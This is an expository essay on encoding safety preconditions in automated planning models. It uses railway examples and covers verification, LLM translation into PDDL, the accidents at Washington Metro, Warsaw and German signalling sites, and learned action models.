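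A list of times for different jobs fits the cases better. The author might allow five minutes for a visual inspection, ten for work with hand tools and twenty for replacing a rail. But a crew may arrive with a machine that isn't on the list, so the author has to decide in advance whether the system should refuse an unlisted job, which causes false blocks, or apply a default time, which may cause a missed hazard.

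The last option is a predicate such as workers-clear-confirmed(S), which only the person in charge of the gang may set. This leaves the judgement with someone who can see the track. But the precondition guarantees only that this person gave a confirmation, not that the workers were clear, and the validator's record won't contain the person's reasons. If the model's author adds an action called ask-gang with workers-clear-confirmed(S) as its effect, the planner will treat the answer as always yes, because actions in a model like this always have their listed effects. The system carrying out the plan has to wait for the real answer, and needs an alternative if the answer is no.

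### How a wrong model passes a bad plan

Even a well-chosen precondition depends on the effects that other actions have. In the single-track model, entering section S deletes clear(S). Suppose the author forgets that line, `(not (clear ?s))`, and leaves everything else as it was. The validator then goes through the plan it rejected earlier:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
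| 1 | enter(T1, S) | at-boundary(T1, S) true, clear(S) true | in(T1, S), at-boundary(T2, S), clear(S) |
| 2 | enter(T2, S) | at-boundary(T2, S) true, clear(S) true | in(T1, S), in(T2, S), clear(S) |
| 3 | exit(T1, S) | in(T1, S) true | past(T1, S), in(T2, S), clear(S) |
| 4 | exit(T2, S) | in(T2, S) true | past(T1, S), past(T2, S), clear(S) |

The validator correctly accepts the plan because every precondition was true in the model and the goal is true at the end, even though the state after step 2 has two trains in the section. The condition clear(S) is still in the precondition of enter, so a reviewer who reads only the preconditions will find the safety rule in place.

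Testing the model with good plans won't reveal the error either. All the preconditions in this model require facts to be true, so leaving an extra fact true never makes an action unavailable, and every plan that was valid before the mistake is still valid after it. A tester has to submit a plan that should fail. The induction proof would also find the error, because enter now leads from n = 0 and c = 1 to n = 1 and c = 1, which breaks n + c ≤ 1.

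Suppose the author instead forgets the effect of enter that puts the train in S. Then no train can leave the section, because exit requires in(t, S). The planner reports that it can't reach the goal, so somebody will notice the mistake on the first day. Mistakes that make a model too strict tend to get corrected because they stop work, but one that makes it too permissive can go unnoticed until a planner uses it.

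### Verifying the domain model

Engineers often look for permissive mistakes with a model checker, a program that searches the states a model can reach for one that violates a stated property. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of actions that led to that state. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) pointed out that some counterexamples are sequences no planner would produce.

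One example is a microwave oven. Starting it with the door open leads to an error state, so a model checker that looks for errors returns the one-step sequence "start oven". But a planner whose goal is to heat food would never choose that sequence, because it doesn't heat anything. The planner would close the door and then start the oven, which causes no error.

In another example, from earlier work, a mission's planner had to schedule five activities that produce data. The buffer held four blocks, and two other activities could empty it. Engineers used a model checker to test whether the planner might schedule fewer than five data-producing activities. It returned a sequence in which both emptying activities came first, while the buffer was still empty. Four data-producing activities then filled the buffer, leaving no room for the fifth. A planner with the goal of scheduling all five would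 have discarded this sequence.

A counterexample that no planner could reach takes time to read, and the designer may add restrictions to remove it. These restrictions can block plans that are safe and perhaps necessary, or even introduce real errors. A long list of irrelevant counterexamples also makes it easier to overlook one that a planner could reach.

Shrinah and Eder therefore include the goal in the search. For a safety property p and a goal g, they ask the model checker to verify

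p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

where F means "at some point". A sequence violates p′ only if it breaks the safety property and also reaches the goal. They also change the model so that no action is possible once the goal is true, because a planner stops there. A planner can do the same search if it gets the original goal together with a trajectory constraint that requires the safety property to fail. In the faulty railway model, either method could return the four-step plan in the table.

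However, each check covers only one initial state and one goal. The method also assumes that the planner never includes unnecessary actions, since an unnecessary action could be dangerous.

Whether a counterexample is irrelevant also depends on who chooses the actions. If a person or another program chooses them and a runtime monitor checks each one against the same model, the sequence may not lead to the goal. Somebody could press start while the oven door is open, so the one-step counterexample describes a real gap, and the designer should make a closed door a precondition of starting.

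### Machine translation into PDDL

Writing PDDL takes training, so researchers have tried using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to translate ordinary sentences into it. But a planner can solve a translated file even if it describes the wrong problem, just as the validator accepted the faulty railway model.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) measured how often this happened. It gave models a domain and a description in words, and asked for a problem file with the objects, initial facts and goal. Its dataset had 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct files from three simple domains, with 15,943 set aside for testing. A program checked whether two files represented the same problem even if they were written differently. Planners could solve 94.4% of the files from GPT-4o, but only 24.8% were correct. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf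 LLMs* (Vyas, Graux et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 pairs drawn at random from the dataset, and the best got about 32% correct.

Newer models have largely closed that gap on the same kind of problem. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026), models could revise their files up to twice after feedback from a parser, a planner, the validator VAL and a second language model acting as critic. On 60 problems from Planetarium, GPT-4.1 mini got 27% right without a worked example. In the same setting, GPT-5.5 got 93% right and Opus 4.7 got 100%.

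Results were less clear for problems with numbers and durations. The checks accepted between 93% and 100% of the files from the two stronger models, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. Rosa and colleagues warn that a file can differ from the reference and still be a good translation, so the share of correct files could be much higher. The critic did not judge faithfulness reliably. When the researchers checked 24 of the study's outputs by hand, its verdicts matched theirs on 13. It had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

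None of these problem files contains a precondition. The closest test of that task comes from Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, who added a short written constraint to each of 200 planning problems in two domains. One constraint is "Do not stack block1 on top of block2". In the reference solution, the action for stacking gets the extra precondition `(not (do-not-stack ?ob ?underob))`, and the initial state gets the fact that this pair is forbidden. (If someone leaves that fact out, the planner may stack the blocks, which is the weakness that "not occupied(S)" had on the railway.) The researchers then ran a planner on each model's PDDL and used VAL to check the resulting plan against the reference. The table gives the percentage of correct plans for 100 problems about stacking blocks:

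| Model | No constraint | With constraint | Constraint added in a second step, with error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97 | 60 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 40 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 65 | 39 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 11 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint often halved performance, though the strongest model lost less. The last column shows results for a partial remedy, in which the model first wrote the PDDL without the constraint, then edited it to add the constraint, and could fix errors that the software reported. When Huang and colleagues replaced all the names with meaningless ones like "action3" and "object1", adding constraints cut performance by two thirds or more. Using PDDL3, which has trajectory constraints, did not help, and the models made more syntax errors in it.

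These percentages combine different kinds of failure. Some files had syntax errors or produced no plan, which stops work but moves no trains. The dangerous files left the constraint out or encoded it wrongly. The models also date from 2025. Rosa and colleagues tested later ones, but without added constraints, so their results don't show how much of this gap remains.

A translator also needs to recognise when a requirement can't be translated. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals collected from employees of a company that tests video games. Most of the goals were written by people who had never used PDDL, and the given domain model could express only 45 of them. The models handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible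 goals. An earlier version of the instructions, without examples of inexpressible goals, had led to many more such errors. This would be a bad way to fail on a safety requirement, because the file would contain a check that looks like the requirement but tests something else.

More recent systems write the whole domain model, including preconditions and effects. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, built an agent that drafts PDDL from a plain description, runs a planner on it and revises it. Its plans worked in a simulator for 89.6% of 106 problems, while earlier translation methods reached at most 45.3%. In one test domain, where coloured rings are stacked on pegs, language models often produced plans that moved a ring from underneath another, because the description omitted the fact that this is impossible. A second model that reviewed the plan could detect the error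 and prompt the agent to correct the PDDL.

A working plan is weaker evidence that a safety rule was translated correctly than that a planner is useful. In the faulty railway model, a planner might happen to send T1 all the way through the section before T2, and a simulator would count that plan as a success even though the model still allowed four plans with both trains in the section. To test a translated safety rule, someone has to check which plans it rejects.

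Access-control rules are easier to test this way because a tester can submit requests that should be refused. *Reparo* (2026) reports that 99% to 100% of policies written by language models were valid after automatic repair. The policies' decisions on test requests matched the expected ones in 98.2% to 99.6% of cases in one policy language, but only 76.3% to 80.2% in another. Agreement was lower in languages where decisions depend on more conditions, so a safety precondition with several exceptions is likely to be harder to write correctly.

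### Checking a translation without a correct answer

Benchmarks come with a reference formula, but a railway encoding its rule book for the first time has none. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes translating a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, some step has changed the meaning, and a language model tries to find and repair that step. The researchers tested this on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Even after repair, the meaning of rules that failed the check changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as that of rules that passed, according to a separate program that compared the English versions.

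Two formulas can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose a rule requires "the section and the track beyond it" to be clear, and the first formula leaves out the track beyond. The English sentence made from that formula will leave it out too, as will the second formula, so the solver will find the two formulas equivalent. A person could still catch the omission by comparing the new English sentence with the original.

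A team at Amazon Web Services instead uses several translators in a service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first released in November 2025) describes how the service turns the policy into logic once, then has three language models translate each answer separately. In its strictest setting, the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows logically from the policy.

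The team tested the service on 563 answers, three times each. It wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions, which the team reports as 99.4% soundness, but it approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. With a single translator, it approved 28% of the correct answers and made 27 wrong approvals. Soundness alone doesn't show whether a system is useful, since one that refused everything would score 100%. When a chatbot's answer is refused, the system may only have to revise it or pass it to a member of staff. On a railway, a check that refused 85% of safe movements would halt traffic or lead people to work around it.

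### Ambiguity in drafting and in practice

Supporters of encoding can reply that all these choices exist whether or not the requirement is encoded. Two dispatchers may disagree for years about what "safe" means without knowing it, but an author who has to write a formula must ask what the word means.

An and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They formalised Ryanair's refund policy and had people review the result. The policy offers a refund if a flight is "delayed by at least 5 hours", but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can also claim. It also doesn't say what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. The solver found a different kind of problem, a contradiction between two rules, and named both. An early sentence in the policy denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later section makes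 exceptions. The automatic translation had missed that these were exceptions, so for a passenger who was denied boarding, one rule granted the refund and the other refused it.

After several person-hours of revision, wrong approvals fell from two to none on 62 test statements, and the share of correct answers that the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test was small and covered a single policy, and the reviewers had used about two thirds of the statements while revising.

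The Ryanair case also shows that much of the clarification happened during review. The first, automatic draft had a formula for every rule it covered, but producing those formulas had not settled what the airline meant. The same problem appeared on a larger scale in the benchmarks that *NeuroSTAR* examined, which pair sentences with formulas. *NeuroSTAR* found ambiguities and inconsistencies in them and removed 48.43% of the data. A person or program had assigned a formula to each of those sentences without resolving the doubts. Comparing independent translations helps when the translators choose different readings, but not when they all make the same assumption.

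Deciding case by case can expose ambiguity too. The first passenger who arrives six hours late and asks for a refund forces the airline to decide what its sentence means. Ambiguity can also surface when two employees give different answers and someone compares them. These studies show that drafting with careful review can find some ambiguities before a passenger is affected. None of them measured how many ambiguities experienced staff would have found in the same documents, so whether drafting finds more is unknown. Reviewers can also only settle the cases they think of, as Hart's toy car illustrates.

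Whatever the reviewers decide has to go back into the written policy as well as the formula. If Ryanair changed only the formula, its passengers and staff would still read the ambiguous sentence.

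## Whether the predicates match the world

A validator checks clear(S) against the model and does not inspect the track. The model gets this fact from an outside source, usually a sensor, a database or a person's report. If the source is wrong, the validator can approve a plan that sends a train into an occupied section, even if the precondition is written correctly.

### From the rails to clear(S)

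Many railways detect trains with a track circuit, which sends an electrical signal through the rails. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the steps for the Washington Metro in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010):

1. A transmitter in a control room feeds a coded signal into the rails at one end of the section.
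2. If the section is empty, the signal runs along the rails to the other end and back to a receiver in the control room.
3. The receiver checks that the signal is strong enough and has the right code.
4. If it passes, the receiver powers a relay, an electrical switch, which lifts. A lifted relay means "section clear".

A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the signal takes that shorter path and too little of it reaches the receiver. The relay then drops, which indicates that the track is occupied. A broken wire or a dead transmitter also makes the relay drop, so these faults stop trains but don't cause collisions. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a component failure can't put it into an unsafe state.

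The Metro's circuits had a fault that worked the other way. On 22 June 2009 a train stopped in a section near Fort Totten station. A stray oscillation in a transmitter's amplifier was leaking through the equipment rack into the receiver, which responded as if it were the signal from the rails, so the relay stayed up as if the section were empty. The train behind was under automatic control. Its permitted speed had dropped to zero, but 39 seconds later it went back up to 55 mph, and the train accelerated into the one in front, killing nine people.

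A reading can be wrong in two ways. The result is a false block if the model has clear(S) as false when it is true, and a missed hazard if the model has it as true when it is false. The Metro's control software looked for both errors by comparing neighbouring circuits. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms for circuits that seemed to report a train that wasn't there, and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to miss a real train. About 100 of the Metro's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms. The Metro classed these alarms as minor, and the computer acknowledged and deleted any that nobody responded to within a minute.

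### The arithmetic of wrong readings

Suppose an action has n preconditions, all of them true, and each has a probability p of reading false by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of a false block is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a planner checks ten conditions and each reading has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With twenty conditions it is 18.2%. To bring the figure for ten conditions down to 1%, the error rate per reading would have to fall to about 0.1%.

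The benefit of extra conditions depends on what they test. A tenth condition that covers a new danger, such as flooding, catches cases that the other nine do not cover, but raises the rate of false blocks from 8.6% to 9.6%. A railway can also use several detectors to check the same fact. The table assumes each detector is wrong 1% of the time in either direction, independently of the others.

| Rule for admitting a train | Empty section refused | Occupied section admitted |
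|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% |
| Two detectors, both must read clear | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three detectors, all must read clear | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Two detectors, either may read clear | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three detectors, at least two must read clear | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring every detector to agree that an action is safe makes missed hazards rare but false blocks more common. A majority vote reduces both errors compared with a single detector, but requires three detectors.

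These figures are too optimistic if detectors fail together. Suppose each detector still misses a train 1% of the time, but a tenth of those misses have a cause that makes every detector miss it. Two detectors then both miss the train about 0.11% of the time, eleven times the figure in the table, and adding more detectors cannot bring the rate below 0.1%. This could have happened at Fort Totten, where the stray signal spread between modules that shared a power source and a rack, so a second circuit on that rack might have failed too. Technicians later tested 1,482 circuits across the Metro and found the same type of oscillation in 82, all with the same manufacturer's equipment. In eight of them, it was strong enough to need correcting.

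A planner wrongly blocks safe actions less often when its readings fail from shared causes. If each of ten readings fails 1% of the time, the planner blocks a safe action 1% of the time when they always fail together and 10% of the time when they never fail together.

False blocks also affect how people treat correct ones. Suppose dispatchers make 10,000 requests to enter a section, and the section is occupied for ten of them. If the check has ten conditions, each wrong 1% of the time, it blocks about 955 of the safe requests and nearly all of the ten dangerous ones. Only about one block in a hundred is correct, so a dispatcher who assumes that a block is a fault will nearly always be right.

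### Reading predicates from images

Robots and software agents often have no dedicated sensor for a predicate, so researchers have tried using vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In Merler, Dainese and colleagues' *ViPlan* (2025), a planner produced the plan and a model answered a yes-or-no question about each precondition, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?". This approach solved 46% of the tasks in a block-stacking domain, where the stronger models read most predicates almost perfectly. In a simulated household it solved only 5%. There, even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on whether something was open, within reach or next to something else, and one attempt could require up to 120 answers. Even at 99% accuracy, the chance of getting 120 independent answers right is about 30%. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports the same pattern with real robots. The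 models classified predicates correctly far more often than the robots completed plans, partly because a single wrong value can make a plan fail.

Merler and colleagues saw both kinds of error. When a model wrongly rejected a precondition, the planner could reach a dead end. When it wrongly accepted one, the agent kept attempting an impossible action. The simulator blocked these attempts without harm, but a section of railway track can't stop a second train from entering.

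If a reading comes with a probability, someone also has to choose the cut-off. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, built a runtime monitor for scripts that operate desktop software. Before each action that changes something, a model classifies from the screen whether the action should run now, and the monitor blocks it if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold. They started correct scripts from unexpected situations, which produced 24 actions that the monitor should have blocked. At a threshold of 0.78, the monitor let 17 of them through with one model and wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs. With another model, it let only 6 through but wrongly interrupted between 9.4% and 25% of correct runs, depending on the setting. Twenty-four actions is a small sample, but the trade-off is the same as in the table. Lowering the threshold would block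 more bad actions but also interrupt more correct runs.

### Facts that nobody knows

After a power failure, a railway may have no reading for section S. PDDL usually counts missing facts as false (the closed-world assumption), so the outcome would depend on how the author worded the precondition. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robot planning, Quartey (2026) notes that this convention is convenient for search but warns against confusing it with incomplete perception. For example, a robot that hasn't looked behind a door has no grounds to conclude that the room is empty.

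One remedy is to give predicates a third value, "unknown". The negation of unknown is also unknown, so clear(S) and "not occupied(S)" now give the same result when the reading is missing. A list of conditions joined by "and" is false if any of them is false, true if all of them are true, and unknown otherwise. The author still has to decide whether the check refuses or allows an action when the result is unknown. Refusing the action causes false blocks whenever a sensor is down, and allowing it causes missed hazards.

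A single "unknown" value also makes the planner handle a remote doubt like a serious one. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) describes a finer method that turns uncertain perception into a set of possible states, so that a planner can avoid actions that would be unsafe in any of them. Suppose the evidence gives a 97% chance that S is empty, a 2.5% chance that a wagon is still there and a 0.5% chance that a maintenance trolley is. If the set must cover 95% of the probability, it can include only the empty section, and the train may enter. If it must cover 99%, it has to include the wagon too, and the train must wait. The paper advises treating this percentage as a risk budget, not a guarantee that the plan will succeed. It also warns that formal guarantees may lead people to put too much trust in a system that still depends on its perception model.

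The author can instead require the system to check first. The precondition for entering becomes "someone has checked S and found it clear", and the plan needs an alternative in case S isn't clear. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) applies this to every action. Its robot takes the preconditions from the PDDL description and checks them one at a time by asking questions about what it sees. If one is false, the robot corrects its record of the scene and makes a new plan. After acting, it checks the effects in the same way. This catches facts that were wrong or have gone out of date, but every check takes time and can be wrong.

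### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. For about nine seconds after the first wheels touched down, the aircraft's logic kept two of its braking systems from working. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died.

The systems were the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, and reverse thrust, which directs engine power forwards. Using either in the air could cause a crash, so the aircraft blocked both until its sensors showed that it was on the ground. The Polish investigators gave the conditions as follows, where C means that the shock absorber on one main landing gear is compressed, W means that its wheels are turning faster than 72 knots, and L and R stand for left and right:

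- Spoilers: (C_L ∧ C_R) ∨ (W_L ∧ W_R)
- Reverse thrust: C_L ∧ C_R

It took a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress each shock absorber.

*Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, with notes by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, gives the sequence. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than the normal landing speed, as their manual instructed. They also banked right against the crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, but the extra speed gave the wings enough lift to keep weight off the left gear. C_L, and therefore C_L ∧ C_R, stayed false until the 1,525-metre point. The spoilers' alternative condition didn't help, because it required the left wheels to be spinning too. By the time the systems unlocked, the aircraft had used another 755 metres of the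 2,800-metre runway.

The crew could not override the lock-out. They had tried braking after the first contact, but the wheel brakes depended on wheel speed and began to work only about four seconds after the left gear registered contact.

As far as the report shows, the sensors correctly registered the left shock absorber as uncompressed. The problem was using "both shock absorbers compressed" to stand for "on the ground". The condition was also partly circular, because the spoilers it blocked would have removed the lift that was keeping it false. If one compressed shock absorber had been enough, both systems would have unlocked at first contact, but a single faulty switch could then have unlocked them in the air. It is also uncertain whether full reverse thrust would have been safe with so little weight on the left side.

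The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the braking logic among the factors affecting their actions. The cockpit display showed a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10. The pilots could still have abandoned the landing. Water on the runway made the tyres slide, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn. According to Ladkin's summary, the investigators also calculated that an aircraft at that ground speed on such a wet runway needed more distance to stop than it had. The nine seconds clearly made matters worse, but the report doesn't establish that the aircraft would have stopped in time without them.

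The pilots' judgement depended on readings too. They believed both landing gears were down when only the right one was, and the tower gave them outdated wind data.

### A display that moved without a train

On 10 February 2024, two German signallers let a high-speed ICE train into a section where a freight train was standing. The country's railway accident investigators reconstructed the events in *Trouble due to operational error Bruchköbel station* (2025).

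The incident began at 8:56, when an electrical defect made an empty section of track at Nidderau station show red, as if a train were on it, and two signals automatically went to stop. A separate display shows each train's number beside the section it is in. Its software treated a signal going to stop as evidence that a train had passed, so it moved the freight train's number into the station while the train was still on the line from Bruchköbel.

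The red light at the station was false, but the Nidderau signaller concluded that the freight train was causing it. The rules required him to find out where the train was, for instance by radioing the driver, and to see the end of it before confirming that the line was clear. He did neither, and told his colleague at Bruchköbel that the train had left the section. The line was still correctly showing as occupied, but both men treated this as a fault. At 9:05 the Bruchköbel signaller used a substitute signal to send the ICE into the section.

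The investigators found that signallers relied on the number display as they did on the signalling equipment, although it was not built to the same safety standard. They had seen this before, in a 2022 collision. According to *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* (2024), a similar display lost track of one train and gave it the number of the next. The dispatcher at Dieburg took a correct "occupied" reading for a fault. The driver of the stationary train repeatedly gave his true position by radio, but the dispatcher believed the display and tried to persuade him that he was somewhere else. The dispatcher then reset the equipment that counts axles in and out of the section, so that it showed clear. Another train ran into the stationary one, and the driver of the moving train died.

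At Nidderau the signaller noticed his mistake and sent an emergency stop order. The Bruchköbel signaller had also given the ICE driver a written order to drive on sight, slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track. According to the investigators, that order made it possible to avoid a collision. It protected the train even though both signallers were wrong about the section, because the driver had to check the track himself.

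## Conditions and consequences nobody wrote down

A train could run into floodwater even with every sensor working, because the railway's formula for "safe" leaves out flooding. A planner will miss some hazards if it assumes that conditions missing from its model don't matter, but assuming that they might matter will make it block some safe trains.

### The qualification problem

McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, named this difficulty the qualification problem. The paper's example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The puzzle doesn't explain how boats work, so a program needs a general rule, roughly that people who get into a boat on one bank and cross in it end up on the other. The rule fails if the boat leaks or has no oars. Its writer can add those conditions, but the rule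 could still fail for a reason not listed, such as a passing hawk dropping something into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

McCarthy's later paper, *Circumscription* (1980), adds that a rowing boat needs unbroken rowlocks that fit the oars. A longer list of conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, because the program has to establish every one before anyone gets into the boat. Even then, someone can always think of another condition.

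McCarthy proposed a rule that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, together with a way of assuming that nothing does. The method, circumscription, treats the obstacles that follow from the known facts as the only ones. Let P(x) mean "x prevents trains from using section S", and let A(P) be everything known about such obstacles. For any description Φ that could replace P,

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

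In words, if the obstacles in Φ are enough to account for the known facts, there are no others. If the known facts include no obstacle, Φ(x) can be "false", and the formula implies that nothing prevents trains from using S. If someone reports a fallen tree, "false" no longer fits the facts but "x is the tree" does, so the formula now implies that the tree is the only obstacle.

In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1986) mostly used circumscription to assume that things are as normal as the facts allow. A railway author could then write "S is not abnormal" as a single precondition, list the causes of abnormality separately, and add to the list as people think of more.

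This default lets a planner act, because a planner that had to rule out every conceivable obstacle would never move a train. McCarthy observed that "a tool can be used unless something prevents it" conveys no information if taken as a statement of fact, but it suggests making a plan that uses the tool.

The same default weakens a safety guarantee. In ordinary logic, a proof remains valid when new facts arrive, but here one report of a fallen tree cancels the conclusion that S is usable. A check that relies on the default therefore proves only that the known facts imply no obstacle. McCarthy called such conclusions conjectures, which are correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. A puzzle's conventions rule out a hidden bridge or sea monster, but someone at a real river should treat the conclusion as a hypothesis and might look for more facts before setting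 off. PDDL planners make a similar assumption without any special logic, because they treat the written preconditions as the complete list.

Some researchers suggested using probabilities instead. McCarthy replied that people usually plan the crossing without thinking of sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Probabilities are more useful for doubts the author can name.

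### Scoring a plan against known doubts

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the writer of a planning domain mark a condition as a possible precondition of an action. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls, so "the ball is light" is a possible precondition of picking one up. The writer can weight each mark by the estimated chance that the condition is necessary (½ by default), and can mark possible effects in the same way.

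Settling every doubt one way or the other produces a complete model, called a completion. With K marks there are 2ᴷ completions. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it works:

R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over the completions Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal

Suppose a modeller working on the railway model is unsure whether a train entering S also needs heated points, a working cab radio and low wind. Tonight the points are cold, T2's radio is dead and the wind is high. A plan to send T2 through works only if none of the three conditions is necessary, which is true in one completion in eight, so R = ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125. Repairing the radio first raises R to 0.25, because it no longer matters whether the radio was necessary. If the modeller thinks there is a 90% chance that the points need heating, R for the original plan falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025.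 Sending the train again wouldn't improve the odds, because the true requirements don't change between attempts. If the points do need heating, every attempt with cold points fails.

The score also depends on what happens when an action fails. Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action with an unmet precondition does nothing and that the plan then continues. In their two-action example, the first action achieves the goal but may need a fact that is false, and the second may also achieve the goal. If the eight completions are weighted equally, the plan works in six of them and scores 0.75. If a failed action ended the plan, the plan would work in only four and score 0.5. When the author is 90% sure that the first action needs the missing fact, these scores fall to 0.55 and 0.1.

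For a safety condition, both assumptions about failure are too mild. If low wind is necessary for safety, a train sent into S in high wind still enters and may derail, instead of staying at the boundary. The robustness score is the chance of reaching the goal, so a plan that fails with the train standing still can score the same as one that fails with a derailment.

Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, proved that calculating the score exactly is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. Thirty marks give more than a billion completions. Their planner, PISA, searches for robust plans directly and can handle much larger problems than an earlier method that translated the task for another kind of planner.

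The method also assumes that one of the completions is the true model. If nobody marked flooding as uncertain, no completion includes it, and a plan can score a perfect 1 even if the section is flooded.

### Requiring whatever held before

*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) describes a planner for settings where failure must be avoided, such as tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient. The planner starts without any written preconditions and has only records of plans that succeeded, with the state before and after each action. If an action ever succeeded while a fact was false, that fact cannot be a precondition for the action. If the fact was true every time, it might be one, so the planner requires it.

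Suppose the records contain three successful entries into S by train T1:

| Fact | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Required from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at-boundary(T1, S) | true | true | true | Yes |
| clear(S) | true | true | true | Yes |
| daylight | true | false | true | No |
| dry-rails(S) | true | true | false | No |
| radio-working(T1) | true | true | true | Yes |

After the first entry, the planner requires all five facts. The second shows that a train can enter in the dark, and the third that it can enter on wet rails. The learned precondition is what remains:

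pre(enter(T1, S)) = {at-boundary(T1, S), clear(S), radio-working(T1)}

The planner requires a working radio because every successful entry in its records had one, although nobody wrote that rule down. The rule is right if drivers need the radio to hear an emergency stop order. If they don't, the planner will hold every train with a broken radio until the records include a successful entry without a working one. The planner can't attempt that entry itself, so a person or another system has to.

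Stern and Juba proved that any action the learned preconditions allow is possible in reality and has exactly the predicted result. It is possible because the learned preconditions include all the real ones. The result is as predicted even when the records leave some of the action's effects unknown. For example, we can't tell from the records whether entering S switches the radio on, because it was already on each time. But the planner only sends trains whose radio is on, so the result is the same either way.

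In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) state the assumptions the guarantee depends on. Each action must have predictable effects, the planner must see the complete state, and each precondition must be a list of simple conditions joined by "and". They consider this reasonable for video games, or for warehouses designed for robots and fitted with reliable sensors. If a railway doesn't record water levels, neither a learned precondition nor a handwritten one can include flooding.

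In these papers, a "safe" plan is one that won't fail, even if it could cause harm. Suppose a dispatcher once let a train into S while another train stood there, and the driver stopped in time. The record shows a successful entry with clear(S) false, so the planner drops clear(S) from the precondition. Someone therefore has to remove such lucky cases from the records before the planner uses them, which takes the same judgement that the method seemed to make unnecessary.

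The method also blocks many good plans. Besides the train with the broken radio, it would block a rescue engine that has to enter an occupied section, unless someone has recorded such a rescue. The planner cannot use any action missing from the records, such as backing out of S. Juba and colleagues proved that the same records cannot establish the safety of any less restrictive model, so under their assumptions only more evidence can remove these false blocks.

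Stern and Juba calculated how much evidence is enough:

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here m is the number of recorded plans, |A| the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe the state, and d the largest number of values any variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will then fail to find a plan for no more than a fraction ε of new problems. The single-track model with twenty trains has 40 actions and 61 true-or-false facts. Setting both ε and δ to 5% gives about 79,000 recorded plans.

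That number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Juba and colleagues reduced it by learning one definition of "enter" for all trains, so it no longer depends on the number of trains. In twelve domains from planning competitions, their program learned the real model from at most two recorded plans. However, the calculation applies only to new problems of the same kind as the recorded ones. A railway's records mostly cover ordinary days, so the problems the planner can't solve may well be emergencies.

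*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) combines two learned models. The pessimistic model never allows a wrong step, and the optimistic model lets an agent check whether a plan might exist. An organisation could run any plan that the pessimistic model allows and reject a request if even the optimistic model has no plan for it. A dispatcher could decide the cases in between.

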